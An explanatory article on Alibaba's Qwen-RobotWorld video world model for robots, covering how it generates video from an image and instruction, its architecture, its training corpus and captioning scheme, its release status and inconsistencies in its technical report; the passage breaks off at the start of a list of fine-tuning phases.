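# Qwen-RobotWorld: Alibaba's video world model for robots

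## What Qwen-RobotWorld is and what a world model does

Qwen-RobotWorld is a video world model for robots. Given a camera image and a written instruction, it generates video of what should happen next. Alibaba's Qwen team, which also makes the Qwen language models, released it on 16 June 2026 alongside two other models, one that controls robot arms and one that steers mobile robots.

The team gives the example instruction "pick up the red cup and place it on the shelf". From that sentence and a photo of a table, the model generates a few seconds of video in which a robot arm grips the cup, lifts it and sets it on the shelf. The model can also show the same scene from two to four cameras at once, such as one on the robot's head and one on each wrist.

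Qwen-RobotWorld outputs only video. It does not provide joint angles for the arm's motors, the force the gripper should apply, the cup's coordinates or a judgment of whether the plan is safe. A person can see in the video that the arm clears the edge of the table, but a robot's controller needs that information as numbers, which another program has to supply.

### World models

A world model is a model that predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report*, write this as a function:

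s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) and a(t) are the state and action at time t, and s(t+1) is the resulting state. The rules of chess define f exactly, but nobody can write down f for a cluttered kitchen table, so researchers train a network on recordings to approximate it. They can predict further ahead by feeding s(t+1) back in with a new action to get s(t+2), and so on. Errors accumulate because each step starts from the previous step's output.

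In a video world model, the states are video frames or compressed versions of them. This is convenient because video is plentiful, but a photo of a cup does not show whether the cup is full, or how heavy or slippery it is. Zhang and colleagues designed Qwen-RobotWorld to use only the picture and the sentence, without readings from the robot's joints or a description of its hardware. It will therefore make the same forecast for two situations that look the same but behave differently.

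The formula also leaves out randomness. The model builds each clip from random noise, so a second run can give a different clip. More accurately, the model draws one sample from p(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the action. One video of the cup arriving safely on the shelf therefore does not show how often it would arrive safely.

The action a(t) can be a low-level motor command, a path made of waypoints, or ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues chose language. They argue that one sentence implicitly carries the whole sequence of movements, the goal and the physical constraints, and that it does so for any robot.

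This choice changes what the model predicts. A world model that takes motor commands predicts what happens if the joints turn by certain angles, which may be that the gripper misses. The sentence about the red cup already includes the result, so the model has to generate the grasp, the path and the speed, and its output is closer to a video of what it would look like if a robot did this. A model could be very good at that and still be poor at showing when an attempt would fail.

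### Policies, embodiments and closed loops

A policy is the program that chooses a robot's actions from its sensor readings, while a world model predicts what would happen after those actions. An embodiment is a particular robot body, such as a one-armed gripper, a humanoid or a car. Policies often transfer badly from one embodiment to another, because a command for an arm with seven joints can't be used to steer a car.

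Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Given the photo of the table and the sentence about the cup, a VLA would return the arm's next small movement, while Qwen-RobotWorld would return a video of the whole task.

A robot works in a closed loop when each new action depends on the result of the previous one. For example, a robot arm reaching for a cup moves two centimetres, takes a new image, detects that the cup has slid and corrects its aim, instead of planning the whole reach from one photo and carrying it out without checking again. In its basic form, Qwen-RobotWorld generates a whole clip from one image and one sentence, with no new observation along the way. To use it in a closed loop, an engineer would have to generate a short stretch of video, have a person or program choose the next action,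 and start the model again from the latest frame.

### Why robotics wants such models

Zhang and colleagues begin with the familiar complaint that training robots in the real world is costly, inefficient and dangerous. A robot learning to shelve cups by trial and error will break some of them. Each attempt happens in real time, and someone has to reset the table afterwards. Trial and error is too dangerous for a car learning to drive in traffic.

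The usual way around this is a physics simulator, a program that uses equations to compute forces and collisions in a virtual scene built by engineers. Zhang and colleagues observe that a substantial share of robot policies are trained in simulators and that virtually all are given their standard tests there. But someone has to model every object in the scene, and simulated images tend to differ from real ones. A learned video model needs only a photo to start from.

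A video world model has no explicit physics. A simulator checks for collisions at every step, but a video world model relies only on what it learned in training to keep a cup from passing through a shelf.

### The problem the Qwen team set itself

According to Zhang and colleagues, existing models fell short in two opposite ways. General video generators, such as OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo, have learned from internet video what the world looks like. But the team argues that they are weaker at modelling contact between a gripper and an object, the fixed lengths of a robot arm's segments, and the consequences of actions. Specialised robot models do better on these points within one setting, but they require actions in the control format of a particular machine, such as joint angles, so they cannot learn from other machines or be used with them.

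To address this, the team describes every action in ordinary sentences. A gripper closing on a cup, a car changing lanes and a camera moving down a corridor then become the same task of producing a video from an image and a sentence, so one model can train on all of them. According to Alibaba Cloud's announcement page, *Qwen-RobotWorld*, the model covers more than 20 embodiments and 500 categories of action, and what it learns in one domain reinforces the others.

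The team's own results don't fully fit this diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues cite Cosmos, from the chip maker Nvidia, and Large Video Planner (LVP) as examples of specialised models that depend on robot-specific formats. Yet they give both models the same written prompts as Qwen-RobotWorld when they compare the three, so Qwen-RobotWorld is evidently not the first to take instructions in plain language. Two general generators also rank above Qwen-RobotWorld on one of the report's four benchmarks.

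The model stands out for the range of machines and settings it learned from together. It is harder to say whether that range helps. To show that driving footage improves the handling of cups, the team would have to train a second model without that footage and compare the two, and Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment.

### The release and what outsiders can use

Alibaba launched the three models together as the Qwen Robot Suite. TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Qwen Robot series with three foundation models for embodied AI* (2026) describes what each one does. Qwen-RobotManip handles manipulation (grasping and moving objects). Qwen-RobotNav follows directions, finds a goal, tracks a target and drives. Qwen-RobotWorld predicts what will happen in all of these settings.

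Wency Chen (2026) reported in *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models* that the suite was already in pilot tests with selected Alibaba Cloud business customers. The claim comes from the company, and Alibaba owns Chen's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*. eWeek's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen's First Suite of AI Models for Robots* also mentions the pilots. Chen does not name the customers or say which of the three models they are testing, or on what tasks.

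To use Qwen-RobotWorld, people outside Alibaba would need either its code and weights (the learned numbers that make up the network) to run it themselves, or an API, a service that runs the model on the company's computers and returns the result. Qwen's documents offer none of these. The technical report links to a blog post, and Alibaba Cloud's announcement contains only a description and a citation. In launch week, the entry for the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had no model or dataset attached.

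The team has been more explicit about the other two models, Qwen-RobotManip and Qwen-RobotNav, which have public pages on the code-sharing site GitHub. Qwen states there that it has "currently no plan to release the model weights" for either model, according to *Qwen-RobotManip* (2026), reading notes that an outside researcher published in August. The notes add that the Qwen-RobotManip page has documentation but no code. Commenters had complained at launch that they could not use the models without weights or training scripts.

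Qwen's statement does not mention Qwen-RobotWorld, and the latest of this evidence is from August, so a release in the autumn of 2026 is still possible. But judging by what Qwen has published, nobody outside Alibaba and its pilot customers can try the model on their own photos or rerun the team's tests.

Qwen-RobotWorld is a different model from Qwen-AgentWorld, a text world model for software agents that Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) presented in *Qwen-AgentWorld* one week later. Qwen has put the weights of one version of Qwen-AgentWorld on Hugging Face for anyone to download, so the team is willing to release some of its world models.

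### Three intended uses

Zhang and colleagues say that "with task-specific adaptation" the model could be used to produce training data, test policies and help robots plan. They do not explain what the adaptation would involve, but the model's inputs and outputs give a fair idea.

Training data is the most direct of the three. Instead of filming a robot shelving cups a thousand times, a laboratory would generate a thousand clips and train a policy on them. In *阿里发布具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列* ("Alibaba releases the Qwen-Robot series of embodied models"), a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Li Jia presents this as a way to ease the shortage of robot data. However, a policy normally learns from camera images paired with the robot's movements at the same moment, and a generated clip supplies only the images. Zhang and colleagues suggest inferring a written description of the action from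 the finished video. To get the movements themselves, a laboratory would need something like an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the robot movements that would produce the change between two frames.

In policy testing, the generated video would replace the real kitchen. The policy would take in a frame and output a movement, the world model would generate the result, and the cycle would repeat. At the end, the testers would count how often the cup reached the shelf. The obstacle is that a VLA outputs movements while Qwen-RobotWorld takes sentences as input, so somebody has to translate between them or retrain the world model to accept movements directly. Translation loses the detail needed to tell a good grasp from one that lands a centimetre too far to the left, since "Grasp the red cup" describes both.

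To plan, a robot would generate a video of an action before attempting it, and perhaps videos of several alternatives. It would then need a way to judge which clip shows the best plan and a way to convert that clip into motion.

Press accounts of the launch left out the condition. Chen describes a model that lets robots simulate how a scene will evolve before they act, and Li writes that rehearsing a movement helps a robot perform it more precisely. The technical report does not support these claims. Zhang and colleagues score the videos and show examples, but they do not use them in any experiment to train or test a policy or to guide a robot.

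## How the model turns an image and an instruction into video

The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* describes a model made of three networks. A language model with 7 billion parameters (weights) turns the instruction into numbers, and a compressor with 127 million parameters does the same with the camera image. A third network, with 20 billion parameters, uses both sets of numbers to generate the video in compressed form, and the compressor then expands it into frames.

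The Qwen team maps these parts onto the formula s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)). The language model supplies the action, the compressor supplies the state, and the third network takes the place of f. The match is loose because the third network generates all the frames of a clip together instead of computing each from the one before.

### Reading the instruction

The language model is Qwen2.5-VL, which also takes images as input. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that turns an image into features, a small network that condenses those features, and a language model that processes them along with text. The Qwen team kept Qwen2.5-VL frozen, meaning its weights stayed the same while the team trained the rest of the system.

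Qwen2.5-VL splits the instruction into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each, layer by layer, taking the earlier words into account. In "pick up the red cup and place it on the shelf", the numbers for "it" can therefore reflect that the word refers to the cup. The team takes the lists from the last layer, known as hidden states, instead of having the model write a reply. A small trainable layer then converts the hidden states to the format of the third network.

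According to the team, Qwen2.5-VL receives only the sentence when the model generates video from a photo. It encodes "red cup" without any information about which object on the table is the red cup, or whether there is one, so the third network has to match the words to the picture. The team's image generator, Qwen-Image, gives Qwen2.5-VL the picture as well as the sentence when a user asks for an edit, and the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) states that this made the results follow instructions better. The team does not explain why Qwen-RobotWorld omits this step.

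### Compressing the image

The photo goes to a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a picture or video into a smaller grid of numbers, called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the picture or video from them. Qwen-RobotWorld uses the Wan-VAE design from Alibaba's Wan video generators, with 54 million parameters in the encoder and 73 million in the decoder.

*Wan* (2025), the technical report on those generators, says the video is compressed by a factor of 8 in height, 8 in width and 4 in time. Each point of the compressed grid holds 16 numbers in place of a pixel's three colour values. A video of 121 frames at 832 by 480 pixels becomes 31 latent frames of 104 by 60 points, which reduces about 145 million numbers to 3.1 million.

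The encoder compresses the first frame only in space, so that frame gets its own latent frame, while each later latent frame represents four frames of video. The encoder is also causal, meaning that later frames do not affect how it encodes earlier ones. The first frame's latents therefore depend on that frame alone, so the world model can use a user's photo as the first frame without needing any video after it.

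The compression loses some detail. The Qwen-Image developers measured how well the Wan 2.1 version of the VAE rebuilds still images of 256 by 256 pixels. Their scores correspond to a typical error of roughly 7 brightness levels out of 255 on ordinary photos and 12 on images full of text. Small print on a bottle could therefore come out illegible even if the forecast is perfect, because the forecast still has to pass through the decoder. The developers retrained the decoder on text-rich pictures for Qwen-Image, which cut the error sharply, but that decoder handles only still images.

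### Turning noise into video

The third network is a diffusion transformer, which generates video by turning random noise into latents step by step. The Qwen team trained it with a method called flow matching. For each training clip, the training program takes the clip's latents z, draws random noise ε of the same shape, and mixes the two:

z(τ) = (1 − τ) z + τ ε

The number τ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the mixture is the clean clip, and at 1 it is pure noise. The team calls τ the timestep, although it measures noise and has nothing to do with time in the video. As τ rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from clip to noise, with the constant velocity ε − z. The network receives the mixture, τ and the hidden states h of the instruction, and it has to estimate that velocity. Training minimises the squared error:

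L = E ‖ v(z(τ), τ, h) − (ε − z) ‖²

v is the network's estimate, and E is the average over clips, noise and values of τ. The Qwen team describes the objective only in words, so this formula is a reconstruction based on the team's convention that clean latents have timestep 0. *Tiresias* (2026), a paper on another language-conditioned world model that builds on Wan, uses the same target, ε − z. The Wan and Qwen-Image developers count τ in the opposite direction, which only flips the sign of the velocity.

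Suppose one number in the latents has the true value 0.8 and the noise drawn for it is −0.4. Halfway, at τ = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2, and the correct velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. To generate video, the program runs the process backwards, starting from the noise value and subtracting the velocity, which gives −0.4 − (−1.2) = 0.8.

One step would be enough if the network could predict the velocity exactly. But many clips fit the same photo and sentence, and at the start the mixture contains only noise, so the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average over all those clips. If the arm could go round a bottle on the left or on the right, the average is a blur of both. The program therefore takes a small step and runs the network again on the slightly cleaner mixture. With each step, fewer clips remain compatible with the mixture, until one is left. The Qwen team does not say how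 many steps it uses. Every step is a full pass through 20 billion parameters, which makes speed a concern for planning.

In the standard procedure, only the starting noise is random. The same noise, photo and sentence produce the same clip, so an engineer can keep the noise fixed, change one word and see how that change alone affects the video.

The team also has to decide how often each noise level comes up in training. It says it draws the levels from a log-normal distribution, but it probably means the logit-normal distribution that Wan and Qwen-Image use, which stays between 0 and 1, because a log-normal distribution would produce values above 1. The team shifts the distribution according to the length of the video. The usual reason is that a long clip repeats much of its content from frame to frame, so hiding that content takes more noise.

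### Holding the first frame fixed

The latents of the user's photo come first in the sequence. The program adds no noise to them and keeps them at timestep 0 throughout, while the later latent frames start at timestep 1 and move down towards 0. The network can therefore treat the photo as fixed and use it as a reference for the colour of the cup, the position of the shelf and the shape of the arm.

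The team also leaves the first frame out of the loss. The user supplies that frame, so the model doesn't need to predict it, and including it would do some harm. The target is ε − z, but the first frame is given without noise and so contains no information about ε. The loss would penalize the network for failing to guess a random number.

A single photo does not show how fast or in which direction things are moving. If it shows a ball above a table, the ball could be rising or falling, so the network generates one motion based on the instruction and on what was common in its training clips. The same mechanism can hold more than one frame fixed, which the team uses to turn videos of human hands into videos of robots.

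### How text and video affect each other

Before the latents enter the transformer, the program cuts each latent frame into patches of 2 by 2 points. Each patch becomes one video token, which covers about 16 by 16 pixels for four frames, or a sixth of a second at 24 frames per second. If a table one metre wide fills the width of an 832-pixel-wide picture, each token covers about two centimetres of the table's width.

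The transformer consists of 60 blocks, and the main operation in each is attention, which lets every token take in information from every other token. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are three lists of numbers. The network compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it adds:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √128) V

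Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. Each block does this in 24 parallel "heads" of 128 numbers each, which together make up the network's width of 3,072 numbers per token.

The model uses a double-stream design called MMDiT. Text and video tokens go through separate weights but share the attention operation in every block. A video token near the gripper can therefore take in information from the word "cup" and from the patches of the photo that show a cup. Information also flows from video to text, so in later blocks the numbers for "red cup" may reflect which object in the photo is red. This could make up for Qwen2.5-VL having encoded the sentence without the photo. In Wan, video tokens instead take in information from the text through a separate operation called cross-attention.

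### Encoding position

Attention by itself ignores order. If someone shuffled the video tokens, each would still take in the same information, so the network needs to know where in the picture and when in the clip a token belongs. Qwen-RobotWorld uses rotary position encoding for this. It treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, regards each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the network then compares a query a at position m with a key b at position n, the result depends only on the distance between them:

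(R(m) a) · (R(n) b) = a · R(n − m) b

R(m) is the rotation for position m. This property lets the network learn a rule such as "take information from the patch to the left, one latent frame earlier" and apply it anywhere in the video. Pairs that rotate quickly with position help distinguish nearby tokens, while pairs that rotate slowly help distinguish distant ones.

A video token has a position in time, height and width. Of the 128 numbers in each attention head, the team assigns 16 to time and 56 each to height and width. It argues that time needs fewer because neighbouring frames closely resemble each other, whereas objects can be anywhere in the picture.

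That can hardly be where the split came from, because image generators used it earlier. Hugging Face's *QwenImageTransformer2DModel* documentation lists the same 16, 56 and 56 for Qwen-Image. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a generator built on FLUX.1-dev, an image model from Black Forest Labs, also has these values. The Qwen team probably kept a setting that already worked. It may suit video too, but the team reports no comparison with a more even split. That comparison would be useful because a grasp can succeed or fail within a fraction of a second.

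### Generating several camera views together

For a robot with several cameras, the program joins the two to four photos side by side into one wide picture. The model generates video from this picture as if it came from a single camera, so the network needs no extra parts. The user then cuts the video into separate views.

The views tend to agree because of attention and the training clips. In all 60 blocks, a token in the wrist camera's strip can take in information from every token in the head camera's strip. In the training clips, the strips always show the same event at the same moment. When the gripper hides the cup from the head camera, the wrist view shows whether the fingers have closed, so a network that uses the wrist view predicts the head view with a smaller error. Training therefore pushes the network to keep the views consistent. Alibaba Cloud calls this a "geometric regularizer"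 and says it teaches the model the shape, depth and layout of objects.

However, nothing in the design forces the views to match. The team describes no input for camera position or direction, apart from what the caption says about the viewpoint, and no step that checks whether a point in one view matches the corresponding point in another. A cup could reach the shelf in one view while still in the gripper in another. The team shows examples of consistent views but does not measure consistency. One way to measure it would be to calculate the cup's position from each of two views and compare the results. Even a perfect match would not show that the forecast is right, since both views could show a successful grasp that would fail in reality.

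### How long a clip can be

The Qwen team does not state a maximum clip length, but it does state that the model handles up to 48,360 video tokens, and the length follows from this if one knows the size of the picture. A common size for Wan models is 832 by 480 pixels. Compression by 8 turns this into 104 by 60 points, and patches of 2 by 2 make 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens per latent frame. *Wan* has the same count, with one token for every 16 by 16 pixels in each latent frame. The limit is then exactly 31 latent frames:

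48,360 / 1,560 = 31

The first latent frame represents one video frame, and each of the other 30 represents four, for a total of 1 + 30 × 4 = 121 video frames. At 24 frames per second, the clip lasts about five seconds.

This is an inference, but several things support it. The division leaves no remainder, which would be unlikely if the team had used a different size. The team converted its general training videos to 24 frames per second and describes the model's resolution as lower than that of general video generators. *YoCausal* (2026), a study of whether video generators capture cause and effect, lists 121 frames at 24 frames per second as the default for one Wan 2.2 model and 832 by 480 pixels as the default for the smallest Wan 2.1 model.

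If the limit applies to the whole wide picture, extra cameras count toward it. The table shows the longest clip for several layouts, calculated the same way.

| Picture | Tokens per latent frame | Latent frames that fit | Frames | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One view, 832 × 480 | 1,560 | 31 | 121 | 5.0 |
| One view, 1280 × 720 | 3,600 | 13 | 49 | 2.0 |
| Two views, 832 × 480 each | 3,120 | 15 | 57 | 2.4 |
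| Three views, 832 × 480 each | 4,680 | 10 | 37 | 1.5 |
| Four views, 832 × 480 each | 6,240 | 7 | 25 | 1.0 |
| Four views, 416 × 240 each | 1,560 | 31 | 121 | 5.0 |

One second is too short for most grasps, so the team presumably shrinks the camera views, although it does not give their size. In the last row, each view has a quarter of the pixels, so each token covers twice as much of the tabletop in each direction.

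A five-second clip is long enough to show a robot arm putting a cup on a shelf, but not clearing a table. For a longer task, an engineer could start a new clip from the last frame of the previous one. In the basic mode, only that frame carries over, so if the arm hides the cup in that frame, the new clip has no record of where the cup was.

### The resemblance to Qwen-Image

Nearly every published dimension of Qwen-RobotWorld matches Qwen-Image, which the same company presented ten months earlier.

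| | Qwen-Image (August 2025) | Qwen-RobotWorld (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion, frozen | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion, frozen |
| VAE | Wan 2.1 design, 54 + 73 million | Wan-VAE design, 54 + 73 million |
| Transformer | 60 double-stream blocks, 20 billion | 60 double-stream blocks, 20 billion |
| Attention heads | 24 of 128 numbers | 24 of 128 numbers |
| Patches | 2 × 2 | 2 × 2 |
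| Position split | 16 / 56 / 56 | 16 / 56 / 56 |

The Qwen-Image developers chose an encoder that handles both images and video so that their model could "serve as a backbone for future video models". *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 contributors to a later part of the image project, and 22 of those names also appear in the Qwen-RobotWorld report's list of 39 authors.

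So the design almost certainly comes from Qwen-Image, but the weights may not. The team may have taken the trained Qwen-Image network and taught it to generate video, or trained a network of the same shape from scratch. No source confirms either. The Qwen-RobotWorld report does not say how the weights were initialized, and it does not list Qwen-Image in its references.

The choice of text encoder makes it more likely that Qwen-RobotWorld reuses Qwen-Image's weights. By May 2026 the image project had moved to the newer Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), but Qwen-RobotWorld came out a month later with Qwen2.5-VL. A team training from scratch would have had little reason to pick the older encoder, while one reusing Qwen-Image's weights would have had good reason to, because that network was trained on Qwen2.5-VL's hidden states. However, the team may have fixed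 its design before the newer encoder was ready, since large projects take months.

Qwen-Image was trained on billions of captioned images. If Qwen-RobotWorld started from Qwen-Image's weights, much of what it can draw may come from those images rather than from the video collection the team describes.

### The claim about rigid robot arms

In generated video, solid objects sometimes stretch or change shape from frame to frame. The Qwen team argues that Qwen2.5-VL helps prevent this because the language model has learned that robot arms are rigid bodies with fixed segment lengths. The team says this knowledge, combined with training on still images, keeps the video close to what is physically possible. It contrasts Qwen2.5-VL with lighter text encoders such as T5 and CLIP. Alibaba Cloud makes the same claim without mentioning the still images.

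As with the driving footage, the test would be to train a second model, this time with T5 in place of Qwen2.5-VL, and compare how much the arm's segments change length over a clip. The technical report contains no such comparison, known as an ablation, for any part of the system. It does compare Qwen-RobotWorld with other developers' models, but those also differ in data, size and training, so the comparisons don't isolate the encoder's effect.

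The proposed mechanism also has a problem. If the hidden states depend only on the sentence, they are the same whether the photo shows a long arm or a short one, so they cannot convey the robot's segment lengths. The transformer has to get those from the photo, and it could have learned from millions of training clips that they stay constant. The hidden states might still associate robot arms with rigid machinery in general, which could help with a type of robot that is rare in the clips. But T5 also represents the words "robot arm" in some way, and nobody has shown that it works less well here.

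The Wan developers did compare text encoders. They found that umT5, a multilingual relative of T5, did better at composition than language models that read text in one direction, as the one in Qwen2.5-VL does, and that training with umT5 converged faster. They give no scores and were making general video, so their result does not refute the Qwen team, but it does show that a larger language model is not automatically the better encoder.

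### What the model represents

Qwen-RobotWorld's latents describe what each part of the picture looks like in each sixth of a second. They don't represent distances, weights or forces separately. The training objectives also concern appearance. The Wan developers trained their VAE to rebuild pictures that look realistic and closely match the originals, and flow matching then trains the transformer to predict the latents.

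The model can still learn geometry and physics indirectly, because they help it predict appearance. A network with some internal estimate of depth will better predict how a bottle hides the cup behind it as the camera moves. A network that has learned that unsupported things fall will do better on clips in which someone drops something. The Qwen team relies on this when it says that the model learns physics from video.

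However, the loss puts little weight on some of the details that matter most to a robot. A cup 48 pixels wide and high fills about 9 of the 1,560 tokens in a latent frame, or 0.6 percent, and the gap between a finger and the cup is even smaller. The team does not mention giving such regions extra weight. Without it, an error about whether the gripper touches the cup can add less to the loss than a slightly wrong texture on the wall behind it. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of robot learning methods, describes this as a general weakness of language-conditioned world models, which focus on how the video looks and may be less physically consistent as a result.

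Some designs give the network additional inputs. *Tiresias* feeds the robot's candidate trajectory into the denoising network alongside the instruction, so its video depends on a particular movement as well as the task.

Researchers could find out how much geometry the model has learned by training a small network to predict depth or contact from the transformer's intermediate activations. They would need access to the model's weights.

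## What the model was trained on

The Qwen team trained Qwen-RobotWorld on about 8.6 million video clips, each with a written description, and calls the collection Embodied World Knowledge. Most of the clips show robot arms or human hands at work, and the rest show traffic, ordinary life and simulated walks through buildings. Qwen-RobotManip has a separate collection.

The team could train one network on all of them because it describes every action in sentences, a method it calls action-language mapping.

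### From commands to sentences

A robot recording usually contains control signals as well as video. For an arm with seven joints and a gripper, these might be eight numbers recorded many times a second. A car has a steering angle and an acceleration, and a robot moving through a building has a heading and a speed. These lists would not be comparable even if they were padded to the same length, because a first entry of 0.3 could be a shoulder angle, a steering angle or a compass direction. Even two seven-jointed arms may measure their angles from different zero positions. *RynnWorld-Latent* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a world model from another Alibaba laboratory, adds that robots differ in how often they receive commands and in what their hardware can do. Videos of people have no control signals at all.

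Describing actions in sentences removes the mismatch, because Qwen2.5-VL encodes sentences the same way for every machine. Footage from a cook's head camera becomes usable once someone describes it, and a user can ask for a new action without knowing anything about the robot's joints.

Alibaba Cloud describes the method as projecting all action signals onto language. That is roughly what happens with the driving clips. The team converts each car's path into waypoints, cuts the video where the manoeuvre changes, and writes the caption from the path, sometimes with help from a vision-language model. For manipulation, however, the team's prompt gives the annotating model the video, the type of robot and the camera viewpoint, but no joint readings, so the captions describe what the arm appears to do. If a wrist turns by 60 degrees and the annotating model labels it as 90, nothing in the prompt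 would correct the mistake.

### The five caption layers

The annotating model describes each manipulation clip in five layers. The first three are an analysis, and the last two are the captions used in training. For a clip of the red cup, they might read like this:

| Layer | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task goal | The intended change, in one sentence | The cup should move from the table to the shelf. |
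| Action detail | Viewpoint, steps, directions, estimated speed and force | Seen from an external camera, the gripper descends slowly, closes lightly on the cup, lifts it, moves right and opens. |
| Physical feedback | Visible consequences | The cup leaves the table, stays upright and comes to rest on the shelf. |
| Long caption | All of the above in 50 to 100 words | Seen from a fixed external camera, a single robot arm with a two-finger gripper moves slowly down over a red cup near the edge of a wooden table. The fingers close lightly around the cup. The arm lifts it straight up, swings to the right and lowers it onto the middle shelf. The gripper opens and withdraws. The cup stays upright throughout and comes to rest without sliding. |
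| Short caption | Viewpoint, robot and main action in 15 to 30 words | External view: a single robot arm with a gripper picks up the red cup and places it on the middle shelf. |

During training, the program picks the long or the short caption with equal probability, so the model learns to follow both detailed descriptions and brief commands. The team's example instruction about the red cup has 11 words, fewer than any caption the template allows, and names neither the viewpoint nor the robot. The photo supplies the missing information, so this may not matter much, but users would probably benefit from writing prompts that resemble the captions.

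The template's instructions also conflict, because the annotating model must estimate the force but must not infer anything that the video does not show. A gripper looks the same whether it squeezes a china cup hard or gently, so "lightly" in the example is a guess. The long caption also reveals the result more fully than a plain instruction does.

A second language model then checks whether each caption is accurate, specific, consistent with the viewpoint and usable as a command. Captions that fail are redone. People review some of the rest, especially borderline cases and rare types of clip. The team also rewrites the prompt for tasks whose captions repeatedly fail, such as pouring. The team does not report how many captions were wrong before or after these checks.

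### What a sentence leaves out

If the arm with eight control values sends them 24 times a second, a five-second clip comes with 960 numbers that record the position of every joint throughout the clip. The caption replaces them with at most 100 words, which can describe the arm swinging to the right but not its exact path or the instant the fingers touch the cup.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of closing the gripper earlier without changing the motion before it. This is easy to do by editing a list of commands but awkward to request in words. *STORM* (2025), a paper on robot manipulation, describes the same problem in training data, where similar instructions accompany very different motions.

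An experiment in *RynnWorld-Latent* suggests how much accuracy a model loses when it takes text instead of the robot's recorded commands. Zhao and colleagues trained a text version of their model and compared it with their main version, which takes the commands. They tested how well both reproduced recordings held back from training, using PSNR, a score for pixel-by-pixel similarity on which higher is better. On a two-armed robot with dexterous hands, the text version scored 19.80 and the main version 21.86. On a wheeled robot with grippers, the scores were 13.60 and 15.96. These gaps correspond to roughly 60 and 70 percent more squared error for the text version.

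PSNR compares each video with one recording, so a model also scores lower if it moves the cup along a different but equally good path. The gap therefore reflects a loss of control more than of realism. Captions as detailed as the Qwen team's long ones might narrow the gap.

Latent actions are another way, besides language, to pool recordings from different machines. The researchers trained the main version of RynnWorld on latent actions before adapting it to a robot's own commands. To produce a latent action, a separate network compares two frames that are four frames apart and summarizes the change in 608 numbers. This works for both human hands and robot grippers, so Zhao and colleagues could train on 23 datasets of robot, human and simulated video without captions. However, users can't type a latent action. They have to extract it from an existing video or train an additional network to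 convert a robot's commands.

According to *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, language is often too coarse to specify precise movements, but it works for imagining tasks, generating data and giving high-level guidance.

### What the corpus contains

The Qwen team gives these approximate figures for the final corpus. The number of general clips follows from their 30 percent share.

| Part | Clips | Share |
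|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, one camera view | 4.3 million | 50% |
| Manipulation, two to four views side by side | 1.6 million | 19% |
| Driving and navigation | 0.2 million | 2% |
| General video | 2.6 million | 30% |

The manipulation clips come largely from public datasets. EPIC-Kitchens shows people cooking from their own point of view, footage of a kind the team included as an example of skilled handling. DROID and RoboMIND show robots doing comparable tasks. Other datasets show long household jobs or fast whole-body movements by humanoids. Most of the footage is real, but the team added photorealistic simulation so the model can also reproduce the look of the simulators developers use to test policies. The corpus also includes paired human and robot videos, which the final count does not list separately.

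Two processing steps limit what the model could learn about failure from this material. The team cuts long recordings into clips that each contain one complete action with a clear start and end. This prevents clips from breaking off halfway through a grasp, but the clips probably include few failures, such as dropped cups. For navigation, the team explicitly says it kept successful episodes.

The other step is frame interpolation, in which a program generates frames between the real ones so that low-frame-rate recordings look smooth. Zhao and colleagues list BridgeData V2, which the Qwen team also uses, at 5 frames per second. If the Qwen team brought it up to 24, about four in five frames are artificial. The team says that interpolation preserves the continuous motion needed to model contact. But if the fingers touched the cup between two real frames, the interpolated frames may show the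 contact at the wrong moment.

The navigation data makes up less than a thousandth of the corpus. It consists of 6,064 episodes in 134 simulated indoor scenes, about 5.8 hours in total, at 256 by 256 pixels. The episodes cover 49.8 kilometres, an average speed of 8.6 kilometres per hour. This is a jogging pace and seems fast for a robot indoors, so one of the figures may be wrong.

### Figures that do not match

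The technical report is inconsistent about how much of the training data is embodied. Its abstract applies the name Embodied World Knowledge to all 8.6 million pairs, but its data section classes only 70 percent, or about 6 million, as embodied and the rest as general video. The lower figure is better supported, since the individual parts add up to it.

The driving counts are harder to reconcile. The team lists 1,744,405 clips in its driving data, 2,405 hours in all, but the final corpus has only about 200,000 driving and navigation samples together. Driving would make up a fifth of the corpus by the first count and about 2 percent by the second. The clips come from four datasets, including 1.34 million from Nvidia's driving dataset and 385,000 from a simulator. Another of the four, Sekai, contains pedestrian and drone videos, not driving. Even if the larger figure counts every camera on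 a car separately, merging the cameras would still leave about 340,000 clips. The team probably used a selection, but it does not say so or explain how it chose.

The number of frames supports the smaller count. The team says that the corpus has over 200 million frames, or about 23 per clip, which is roughly one second of video at 24 frames per second. At that rate, the 2,405 hours of driving video alone would account for all of them. But the frame count is also doubtful, because the team describes pretraining on over 200 million "observation samples" from general video platforms alone. Either an observation sample isn't a frame, or one of the two statements is wrong.

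### The training curriculum

The team trained the model in two stages, from general to specialized. The first stage, pretraining, began with generating still images from text. The team then added two tasks, generating video from text alone and from text plus a first frame. It kept the image task because the model learns sharp, stable shapes from images, and the team expected this to carry over to video and keep objects from deforming. The videos show nature, daily life and sports, and include first-person recordings of people using their hands.

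The second stage, fine-tuning, turns this general video generator into a robot model in four phases:

1. The model learns manipulation from single camera views of robots and human hands.
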